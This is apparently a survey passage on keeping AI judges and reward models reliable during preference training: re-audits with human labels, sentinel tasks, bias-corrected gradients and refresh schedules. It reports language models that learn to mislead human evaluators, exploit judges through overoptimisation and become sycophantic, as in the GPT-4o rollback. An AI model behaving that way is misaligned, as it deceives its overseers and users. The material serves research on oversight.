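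The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved more outputs after training and missed more errors. Wen and colleagues calculated false-positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so that the rates would be comparable.

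| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Human false-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence.

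A later attempt to replicate part of the work casts doubt on how typical the result is. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions no longer came with enough information to answer them. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it.

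They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer policy model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. In another run, they kept the newer policy model but restored the original flaws, cutting the passages short for the policy and withholding them from the reward model. The policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain models in the other two settings.

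Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

The human error rates are still valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The dispute is about whether ordinary training would produce such models. The replication suggests that the risk is greatest when neither the policy nor the judge has what it needs to determine the right answer, so teams should check for that before training. A related study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports that training on feedback made evaluators more satisfied but also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims. It doesn't replicate the tests of human accuracy.

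### Labellers who rely on AI

People may also repeat an AI's mistakes because checking takes effort. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) analyse annotators who see an AI's suggested label and can accept it or check it. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and an annotator who makes effort e catches a share q(e) of its mistakes, the final label is correct with probability

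1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

Checking an AI's suggestions can raise an annotator's accuracy by at most the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, an annotator who accepts every suggestion is already 99% accurate, so paying for accuracy gives them almost no reason to check.

Yin and colleagues prove that, under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. In a simple version of their model, suppose that catching every mistake costs the annotator 50 cents' worth of effort per task. To make catching 80% of mistakes worthwhile, the team would have to pay $16 per correct label if the AI errs 5% of the time, and $80 if it errs 1% of the time.

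Their remedy is to add sentinel tasks, in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and the team already knows the right answer. Annotators earn a bonus for each sentinel they correct. Because they can't tell which tasks are sentinels, they have a reason to check them all. If 10% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $8, the same annotator would again catch 80% of mistakes, and the average bonus would be only 64 cents per task, however accurate the AI was.

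A team can make sentinels by altering the AI's suggestions or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. In simulations, the method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The simulations assume that annotators respond to incentives as the model predicts, and Yin and colleagues didn't test the method on people.

The simplest precaution in a re-audit is to hide the judge's verdict from the annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which AI suggestions moved people's labels towards the AI's and didn't save time. Using those labels to evaluate the AI raised its score on some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

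Showing people the judge's verdict only when they disagree with it has a similar effect. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, annotators reconsidered only those cases after seeing the judge's label and reasoning. Agreement rose from 0.79 to 0.97, but the paper warns against treating the higher figure as an independent measure. This kind of review can remove disagreements, but it can't find answers that both the annotators and the judge got wrong.

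Even if the team hides the AI judge's verdict, annotators can still consult their own chatbot. Sentinels can help detect this too, if the team chooses outputs known to fool AI models. The team should leave these sentinels out of the re-audit's estimates, because they aren't a random sample of the policy's outputs.

### What labellers believe about the model

People's preferences can also depend on how capable they think a model is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), people chose between pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it crash, and a third watched no introductory video.

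People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who saw safe driving did (p = 0.015, 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introduction. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

Annotators who hear that a new version is much better could judge it differently, although driving videos differ greatly from written answers, and such beliefs may matter less when people judge correctness than when they judge risk. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative examples of the current policy's behaviour before they give preferences for training. In a re-audit that compares versions, the team should also keep the introduction the same and hide which version wrote each output.

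### Checks on the labels

Having several people label the same output shows how much random error the labels contain. If two people independently mislabel an output with probability h, they disagree with probability 2h(1 − h), so 18% disagreement implies an error rate of about 10%. A team that can collect 300 labels could measure this error and still cover 240 outputs by collecting one label for each output and two extra labels for a random 30 of them.

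Giving the same person an item twice, with different wording or in a different order, tests whether their answers are stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in their analysis. A team should therefore set its exclusion rule before it sees the results. Even consistent annotators may understand the question differently. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

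Asking annotators for written reasons is a weak check on their labels. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses, then secretly showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. The participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and their explanations were no shorter than explanations of real choices.

Expert review can find mistakes that ordinary annotators share, provided that the experts have enough time and don't see the earlier verdicts. They should review a random sample that includes outputs on which people and the judge agreed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes the labelling of text in several languages, annotators make their own judgments before seeing the AI's, and an expert then reviews mainly the disagreements. In a re-audit, that kind of review would miss outputs that had misled both the annotators and the judge.

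Tasks with objective answers provide the strongest check where they exist. In every re-audit, a team can include mathematics problems with an answer key or programming tasks with hidden tests, and have people label the current policy's answers without seeing the key. This measures the human false-positive rate directly. About 33 wrong answers would usually be enough to detect a rise in that rate from 41% to 65%. The smaller of the two increases in the reading task was almost that large. The answers have to come from the current policy because people may still spot the errors in old answers while missing those in new ones.

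## What should be done with the new labels?

If a re-audit shows that the judge still separates good outputs from bad ones, correcting the reported score may be enough. If the judge has lost some of that ability, the team can reduce its weight, update it or use the human labels directly in training. If it has lost most of that ability, the team should stop training against it, and should also return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) if the outputs have become worse.

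Most of the training experiments in this section use answer keys, other models or deliberately altered labels instead of new human labels. The main study of judge refreshes uses human labels, but not on outputs from a policy trained against the judge.

### Matching the response to the audit

This table lists the responses roughly in order of cost. No study compares all five, so the conditions come from how each response works.

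| Response | Audit result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Report a corrected score | The judge's average error has changed, but its discrimination has barely fallen |
| Reduce the judge's weight in the reward | Discrimination has fallen but is still well above zero for every kind of output |
| Re-prompt or retrain the judge | The judge makes mistakes of a recognisable kind, and there are enough labels to correct them and test the result |
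| Correct the training gradient | Errors remain after a refresh, and people or an answer key can keep labelling on-policy outputs |
| Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint | Discrimination is close to zero, or the outputs are worse than an earlier version's |

Correcting the score with PPI changes the reported score but doesn't affect what the policy learns. The corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight on the judge, even if the judge is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

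This is enough when the judge has become more lenient towards good and bad outputs alike. Many training algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect. The policy learns from the gap between the average rewards for good and bad outputs. For an accept-or-reject judge, this gap is its discrimination. If the true-positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-positive rate from 0.20 to 0.30, the pass rate rises by ten points but the gap is still 0.60.

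If discrimination has fallen, the team can give the judge less weight. This helps only if something else then has more influence, such as a reward from hidden tests or the KL penalty.

A judge's overall discrimination can also look usable when the judge favours one kind of bad answer over good ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers, 20% of clumsy bad answers and 95% of fluent bad answers. If 80% of the bad answers are clumsy, its false-positive rate is 35% and its discrimination is 0.55. But fluent bad answers are rewarded more on average than good ones, so training will produce more of them at any weight. *Checking the Checkers* reaches the same general conclusion, that errors the policy can learn to trigger matter more than the error rate. The team should therefore calculate discrimination separately for each recognisable kind of bad output.

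### Updating the judge from regular feedback

Rewriting the judge's prompt is quick when people can describe the judge's mistakes, such as overrating long answers. Retraining can correct mistakes that are harder to describe, but it can also make the judge worse.

*VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating a judge as new batches of human-verified labels arrived. In one test, Qwen3 judges marked cases in a confidential auditing task as critical or non-critical. The judges first learned from about 65,000 older cases, and most then received four batches of feedback. The table shows the percentage of critical cases each judge found in two sets it had not trained on, one of 2,634 earlier cases and one of 894 later cases.

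| Judge | 8B, earlier cases | 8B, later cases | 14B, earlier cases | 14B, later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 85.8 | 65.7 | 82.6 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary retraining on each batch | 72.5 | 57.6 | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| VERA | 86.0 | 72.7 | 85.3 | 75.8 |

After ordinary retraining, the judges missed more critical cases than the unchanged judges did, even among the later cases. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their F1 score on the later cases, which combines both kinds of error, improved. A judge that changed this way during preference-based training could look better overall while accepting more bad outputs, so a team should check both error rates after updating a judge.

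VERA uses the judge's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right. When it retrains the judge, it penalises repeated mistakes, most heavily where this estimate was low. It also limits how much the judge changes from its previous version, with a looser limit on cases the judge got wrong. It keeps examples where the estimate was badly off, such as wrong verdicts rated likely to be right, and mixes them into later updates.

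Xu and colleagues also updated judges with 31,340 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in five batches. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can resist misleading answers, the 14B judge reached 70.2%, compared with 57.1% for the better of two standard training methods. It gained 1.6 to 3.2 points on three other tests. However, the updated judges became less accurate on the safety questions in another test, RewardBench 2. Testing on a frozen reference set can show whether an update has made the judge worse on older kinds of output.

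### Why the new judge needs a separate test

A retrained judge may get its training examples right because it has learned those particular answers, so its accuracy on them can overstate its accuracy on new outputs.

Suppose people label 300 on-policy outputs, 90 of them bad, and the team retrains the judge on all 300. The new judge accepts 9 of those 90 bad outputs, so its false-positive rate appears to be 10%, but it accepts 35% of bad outputs that it hasn't seen. If 70% of new outputs are good and the judge accepts 95% of those, it passes 77% of new outputs. Correcting this with the apparent error rates gives

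(0.77 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.79,

which is nine points too high.

Choosing among prompts creates the same problem without any retraining. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, and the team tests each on 100 labels, the best one will score about 86% on average, with the extra six points due to luck.

All 300 labels can be used to audit the old judge, because they weren't used to develop it. To audit the new judge, the team has to set some labels aside at random before it retrains the judge or edits the prompt. A reserved set of 100 will include about 30 bad outputs, enough to reveal a large failure but not a small one. If the team keeps revising the judge until it passes on those 100, they will no longer be an independent test either.

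Xu and colleagues did not use their later cases for training or for choosing settings. They scored each feedback batch with the updated judge to decide which examples to keep, and they state that those scores are not an independent evaluation.

### Putting human labels into the gradient

A team can also keep the same judge and correct its effect on training. Each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's weights. Errors in the judge's labels cause errors in this gradient.

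One approach applies the error-rate correction for pass rates to each single verdict, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0:

(verdict − false-positive rate) / discrimination.

If a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, the corrected reward is 1.17 for an acceptance and −0.50 for a rejection. Good answers then receive an average reward of 1 and bad answers an average of 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

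*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The correction, using error rates estimated from data, improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. The method needs positive discrimination and, like the pass-rate correction, goes wrong when the policy learns to write more convincing wrong answers. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.60 and the team keeps using 0.30, bad answers receive an average reward of 0.50 instead of 0.

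Prediction-powered training applies the PPI++ formula to gradients and doesn't need to assume how the judge makes mistakes. People label a small sample of outputs, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one. The gradient is

g(human, small) + λ × [g(judge, large) − g(judge, small)],

where each g is the average gradient from those labels on that sample. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, developed a version that adjusts λ during training.

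This gradient is unbiased if both samples are random draws from the same outputs. The judge's gradient then has the same average on each sample, however wrong the judge is, so the bracketed term averages zero and leaves the average gradient from human labels. As in PPI++, the bracketed term corrects for chance differences between the two samples.

The best λ again falls as the judge gets worse. With n human labels and N judge labels, Shoham and colleagues recommend

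λ = [N / (N + n)] × σ² / (σ² + σₑ²),

where σ² measures how much the human-labelled gradient varies between outputs and σₑ² how much the judge's error in the gradient varies. If N is very large, λ is 0.8 when σₑ² is a quarter of σ², and 0.2 when it is four times σ².

The argument fails if the human-labelled sample comes from an older policy. Suppose the gradient is a single number, and that on current outputs human labels would give 2 and the judge's labels give 5. If λ = 1 and the small human-labelled sample is drawn from current outputs, the estimate averages 2 + (5 − 5) = 2, which is correct.

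Now suppose the small sample consists of older outputs, for which human labels give 4 and the judge's labels give 4.5. The estimate averages 4 + (5 − 4.5) = 4.5, more than twice the correct value, because the formula subtracts the judge's old error of 0.5 instead of its current error of 3. Setting λ to 0 doesn't fix this, because the human labels alone give 4, which is the correct gradient for outputs the policy no longer produces.

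### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

With few human labels, an unbiased gradient can be so noisy that a slightly biased one works better. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the prediction-powered gradient can't fall below S/n, no matter how many outputs the judge labels, where n is the number of human labels used in the step and S is the variance per human label that the judge's labels can't explain. The paper also cites a proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

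ABC-Align therefore corrects only part of the judge's bias. Let B be the size of the difference between the gradient from the judge's labels and the gradient from human labels, both averaged over all outputs. The method gives the human correction a weight of a, which leaves a bias of (1 − a)B. With unlimited judge labels, the expected squared error of the gradient is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n.

The first term is the remaining bias, squared, and the second is noise from the human labels. The sum is smallest at

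a* = B² / (B² + S/n).

When a* is close to 0, the method relies almost entirely on the judge's labels. When it is close to 1, the human labels correct nearly all the judge's bias. More human labels make S/n smaller, which also raises a*.

Suppose S is 4 and there are 100 human labels, so S/n is 0.04. This table shows how the best weight changes as the judge becomes more biased.

| Judge's bias, B | Weight on the human correction, a* | Squared error, judge only | Squared error, unbiased method | Squared error, best mixture |
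|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.038 |

As B rises from 0.1 to 1.0, the team should cut the uncorrected share of the judge's bias from 80% to 4%. An outdated estimate of B can therefore cause a large error. If the team still uses a = 0.20 when B reaches 1.0, leaving 80% of the bias uncorrected, the squared error is about 0.64, 16 times that of the unbiased method.

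For reinforcement learning, Frankel and colleagues estimate B at every step from newly labelled outputs of the current policy. They split these outputs in half and measure the judge's error in the gradient on each half. Multiplying the two errors estimates B², because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other and cancels out on average.

The method was tested on reward models, using Llama 3.2 3B and a public preference dataset whose own labels served as the human labels. About 5% of the comparisons, roughly 4,000, kept those labels, and judges of varying quality labeled the rest. The table gives the trained reward model's accuracy on new comparisons.

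| Judge's agreement with the reference labels | Human labels only | Human and judge labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every judge, but its theory doesn't fully explain the results. In the last row, the judge agreed with the reference labels no more often than chance, so ABC-Align should have done about as well as human labels alone, but it did five points better. Its best result also came with the second-best judge rather than the best. Giving less weight to noisy gradients may help training whatever the judge's quality, and chance may explain some of the differences.

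In two other experiments, Frankel and colleagues trained policies directly. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, they simulated the judge by reversing 10% of the labels at random. With 5% of the human labels, ABC-Align's policy ranked 72% of new pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for human labels alone. A policy trained on six times as many human labels, without the judge, reached 68%.

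With GRPO on school mathematics, accuracy was 72.1% with 5% of the prompts graded against an answer key, and 75.2% with 30%. The unbiased correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. People would struggle to replace the answer key, because every training step needs new labels and each prompt gets eight answers, so a re-audit of 300 labels would cover only 37 prompts.

### When people and the judge labelled different responses

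A team may have human labels on one set of responses and AI labels on another. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine the two with importance weights. Their first method, debiased DPO, minimises

loss on AI-labelled pairs − weighted average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on human-labelled pairs.

The second part estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the loss. Each human-labelled pair gets the importance weight for pairs described earlier.

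Their second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the policy's response to a reference model's. At each step, the judge compares new responses, and the reweighted human labels correct its average error. Unlike DPO, DIPO doesn't assume that preferences come from an underlying score for each response.

The methods make three main assumptions about the two datasets.

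- Both use the same mix of prompts.
- The source of the human-labelled responses could also have written the responses that the correction has to cover. For debiased DPO, these are the AI-labelled responses, and for DIPO they include anything the current policy writes.
- Very large weights are rare, and the team either knows the probabilities behind them or can estimate them well.

For debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues prove that errors in the weights matter less when the judge usually agrees with people. But when a policy learns to exploit the judge, disagreement becomes more common and the old human-labelled responses become less representative. The correction is therefore least reliable when the policy is exploiting the judge, which is when the team needs it most.

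In their experiments, the reference labels came from models rather than people. For summaries, the judge was deliberately biased towards longer ones, and Claude Haiku 5.5 provided reference labels for 20% of the data. In Haiku's evaluation, the policy trained with debiased DPO beat the dataset's own summaries 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 81.6% for DPO on reference labels alone. DIPO's correction raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% in Haiku's evaluation but lowered it slightly in GPT-6 Luna's.

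The importance weights contributed little. Debiased DPO still reached 74.0% with the estimated ratios between the two datasets set to 1, so 2.2 points of its 2.8-point gain came without reweighting. DIPO limited its weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, and a wider range lowered its win rates. The results support using some reliable labels to correct a biased judge, but they don't show that reweighting old labels can correct for a large policy shift.

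### Stopping and going back

If the judge's discrimination has fallen almost to zero but the outputs are no worse, the team can pause, refresh the judge and continue from the current policy. If human labels show that quality has fallen, the team should return to an earlier checkpoint, which it can choose by having people label outputs from several checkpoints. It should also change the judge or the reward before resuming, or training may fail the same way again.

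The decision is harder when the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

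OpenAI trusted the favourable metrics and completed the launch on 25 April, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Within two days, it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

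OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a reward can therefore have the same effect as reducing the weight of an existing one, so a team should re-audit after either change.

The favourable metrics included user feedback, but this was probably a poor independent check on the update because the new reward also came from user approval. OpenAI says such approval can favour more agreeable responses. The testers had noticed a real problem, but their impressions weren't enough to establish how common it was.

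A small labelling exercise could have helped settle the question before launch. If annotators had checked about 100 responses from each of the old and new versions for flattery, that would usually have been enough to detect a rise from 10% to 25%. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on testers' judgments, even when user tests look good.

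## What schedules have been tried, and with what results?

Developers have renewed the labels used for an AI judge at intervals from a few training steps to more than a month. Labels collected during training have usually produced better policies than labels collected only at the start. There is much less evidence on how long the interval should be, and some of it favours longer intervals.

Nearly all of this evidence is about refreshing judges rather than re-auditing them. The reference standards include human raters, gold judges and, in one case, the trained model's own behaviour.

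### Labelling only at the start

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training.

That variant performed poorly. The agent's behaviour changed as it learned, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue alongside training.

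Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The two style tasks were to continue a book passage in a positive tone and to continue one with vivid description. The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In each labelling query, people chose the best of four outputs. They saw only the original model's outputs in the offline version, while in the online version they labelled the current policy's outputs throughout training.

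The online version set a target for the number of labels at each point in training:

labels before episode n = L₀ + (L − L₀) × [1 − (1 − n/N)²].

L₀ is the number of labels collected before training, L is the final number, and N is the total number of episodes (2 million), each consisting of one prompt and one response. Under the formula, 44% of the additional labels are due by a quarter of the way through training, 75% by the halfway point, and 94% by the three-quarter point.

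Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before the run and then 19 more times, at evenly spaced label counts. If those retrainings divide the additional labels into 20 equal parts, 15 of the 19 fall in the first half of the run. The first comes after about 50,000 episodes, and the last two are about 185,000 episodes apart. This schedule suits a judge that deteriorates early, as Zhou's did, but it would leave few new labels for late failures like those Liu and colleagues saw after 700 to 1,000 steps.

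The table shows how often people preferred the online policy to an offline policy trained with the same number of labels. Each row covers 1,024 passages or articles, with a majority vote of three people on each.

| Task | Human labels | Preference for the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
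| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its table of results gives 64%.)

Online labelling made no clear difference to the style tasks, and Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because those tasks need very little data. The style policies were trained to a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats from the original model. At that distance, a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs still gave a useful reward, so a large KL divergence doesn't prove that a judge has become unreliable.

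The advantage for summaries is less certain than 1,024 comparisons would suggest, because training the same model twice can give quite different results. On Reddit posts, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. Extra labels should not make a policy that much worse, so chance differences between runs may be almost as large as the gain from online labelling. However, both summarisation tasks favoured the online policy.

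### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

Continuous labelling was difficult to run because training had to pause whenever the labels fell behind the target, and a bug in any part of the system stopped everything. Quality control also suffered, because by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that person's labels could already have influenced the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished.

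Frequent labelling also didn't stop the summarisation policies from learning to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in those of news articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were mainly checking whether a summary had been copied, because that was a quick test of accuracy. Collecting such labels more often would only have reinforced the copying.

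They recommended batches instead. A team would label outputs from the starting policy, train the reward model, and freeze it while training the policy. It would then label outputs from the new policy and repeat. This gives the team time to check each batch before using it.

Later teams settled on roughly weekly batches, including Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai's team wanted to make its reward models more robust and better calibrated, and blamed their shortcomings on a lack of high-scoring responses in the training data. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 had a similar purpose.

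Both schedules were a response to changes in the policy's outputs, which elapsed time doesn't measure. In five-day runs like those Liu and colleagues studied, a weekly check might not happen until training had ended.

A schedule for refreshing the judge can also be used to re-audit the old one, if each batch of labels includes a random sample of current outputs. Ziegler and colleagues collected similar data throughout training by having people compare two outputs from the original model with two from the current policy. They used the results to track the policy's progress and could also add them to the reward model's training data.

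### Four rounds with a gold judge

Wolf and colleagues studied repeated refreshes in the most detail. They trained a small policy, Pythia 410M, on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of tasks for simulating human feedback. The gold judge had 7 billion parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million.

Each round had three steps.

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge chose the better response in each pair.
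2. A new reward model learned from these comparisons, either alone or together with earlier ones.
3. The policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated most versions with eight random seeds. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the original policy kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence.

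Most methods gained little after the third round. Gao and colleagues' untested formula gives a similar pattern. The gain from dividing a run into k stages is proportional to log k, so going from three stages to four adds only about 40% as much as going from one to two. The match is loose because Gao and colleagues assume that the policy continues from stage to stage, while Wolf and colleagues' best method restarted it each time.

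Although the gains shrank, some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method, so the judge was still not fully reliable. A team could reasonably refresh its judge less often after a few rounds but would still have reason to re-audit it.

Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage probably came from having more data, since the fourth reward model learned from four batches. But using only the newest batch also improved greatly on the first round with the same number of comparisons, so the source of the labels also mattered.

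Combining old and new reward models was less effective than pooling the data. Averaging the models' scores or weights did little better than using the newest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, some combinations nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

The choice of starting policy had a large effect, and restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite a new reward model each time. They attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which left later training with less to learn from. Mixing the latest policy's weights with those of an earlier starting point led to improvement on average, but the worst runs still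 did not recover.

A late check can therefore be harmful if the team plans to continue from the latest policy, because retraining the judge may not undo the damage to that policy. The team needs to keep earlier checkpoints so it can go back to one. A team that restarts every round risks less but loses any useful training the policy has already had.

All the rounds had the same length, so the study doesn't show whether 3,000 or 12,000 steps would have worked better. It also relied on far more checking than people could do. The gold judge regularly scored held-out responses, producing 40,000 scores per round, while refreshing the reward model took 1,000 comparisons.

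### When frequent refreshes did not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, compared retraining a reward model on reweighted old labels after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 training samples. The longest interval gave the highest final gold score and a better score for a given KL divergence.

They suggest that the problem comes from the value function, a reward predictor that their method resets with each new reward model. Its predictions are poor until it has learned the new rewards, so with short intervals the policy spends more of its training relying on poor predictions. They recommend training until the policy stops improving against the current reward model before switching to the next.

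This explanation is a hypothesis. In the separate test described earlier, resetting the value function and optimiser without changing the reward model did no harm, although more frequent resets might do some. The interval comparison also used only one run per setting and no new labels.

The result is weak evidence about re-audits, because a re-audit doesn't change the judge or the value function. It may not apply to every refresh either, since some methods, such as GRPO, have no value function to reset. Even 25,000 samples is a long interval compared with Zhou's experiment, where the judge became nearly useless after 512 graded answers.

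Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested much shorter intervals in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as how likely a change to a prompt was to change their answer. They found the correct label by running the model with and without the change. Training alters the model, so labels computed beforehand can go out of date, as a judge's calibration can.

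The experiment on this task compared fixed labels with labels recomputed at intervals from the current model. The scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce example answers, used two answer formats, one called simulation and one containing only the label.

| Training method | Steps between refreshes | Score with fixed labels | Scores with refreshed labels |
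|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, simulation format | 30 to 125 | 0.731 | 0.718 to 0.725 |
| Supervised, label only | 30 to 125 | 0.667 | 0.633 to 0.693 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 to 23 | 0.700 | 0.506 to 0.665 |

In supervised training, refreshing the labels added 25% to 60% to the running time without a reliable benefit. Two label-only settings, both refreshed every 30 steps, did beat the fixed labels. But in a separate comparison of formats, label-only training averaged 0.708 over five runs, higher than either result, so the gains may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour had changed too little after about 250 steps for new labels to help.

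Every refreshed reinforcement learning run scored below the run with fixed labels. At each refresh interval, refreshing with 500 examples did worse than refreshing with 100, so noise from small samples doesn't explain the losses. But on a broader set of self-prediction tasks, the best refreshed run scored about the same as a run on the full data without refreshing (0.039 and 0.037), so the harm was clearest on the task used for training.

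These labels described what the model did, so the model could not earn a higher reward by persuading a judge that a bad answer was good. The study supports checking whether anything has changed before relabeling the data. It isn't evidence that a judge under training pressure will stay reliable for 250 steps.

Updating the anchor more often worked better in *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), which trained a model to solve mathematics problems with tools. The anchor is a frozen checkpoint that attempts the same tasks as the model being trained. Within five rounds of about 24 hours each, the best average mathematics score was 56.3 when the anchor was updated every round, 54.4 when it was updated every two rounds, and 53.3 when it was never updated.

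The experiment is only loosely comparable to a judge refresh, because its anchor is a reference policy and it used no human labels. It does show that frequent updates are not harmful in general. According to the paper, the three settings tested don't isolate the effect of the checkpoint's age or establish the best schedule.

### Schedules in working products

Companies that use AI judges in their products have published some of their schedules, but none has reported a comparison of different intervals.

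Netflix has the clearest example of regular human re-audits. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short explanations of why a member might like a film or programme. During a five-week test, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Each week, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, and the majority label served as the reference.

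The sample had fixed proportions of explanations that the judge had accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected, so the team could compare one week with the next. It also favoured recently added titles, where the team expected the judge to make new kinds of mistake.

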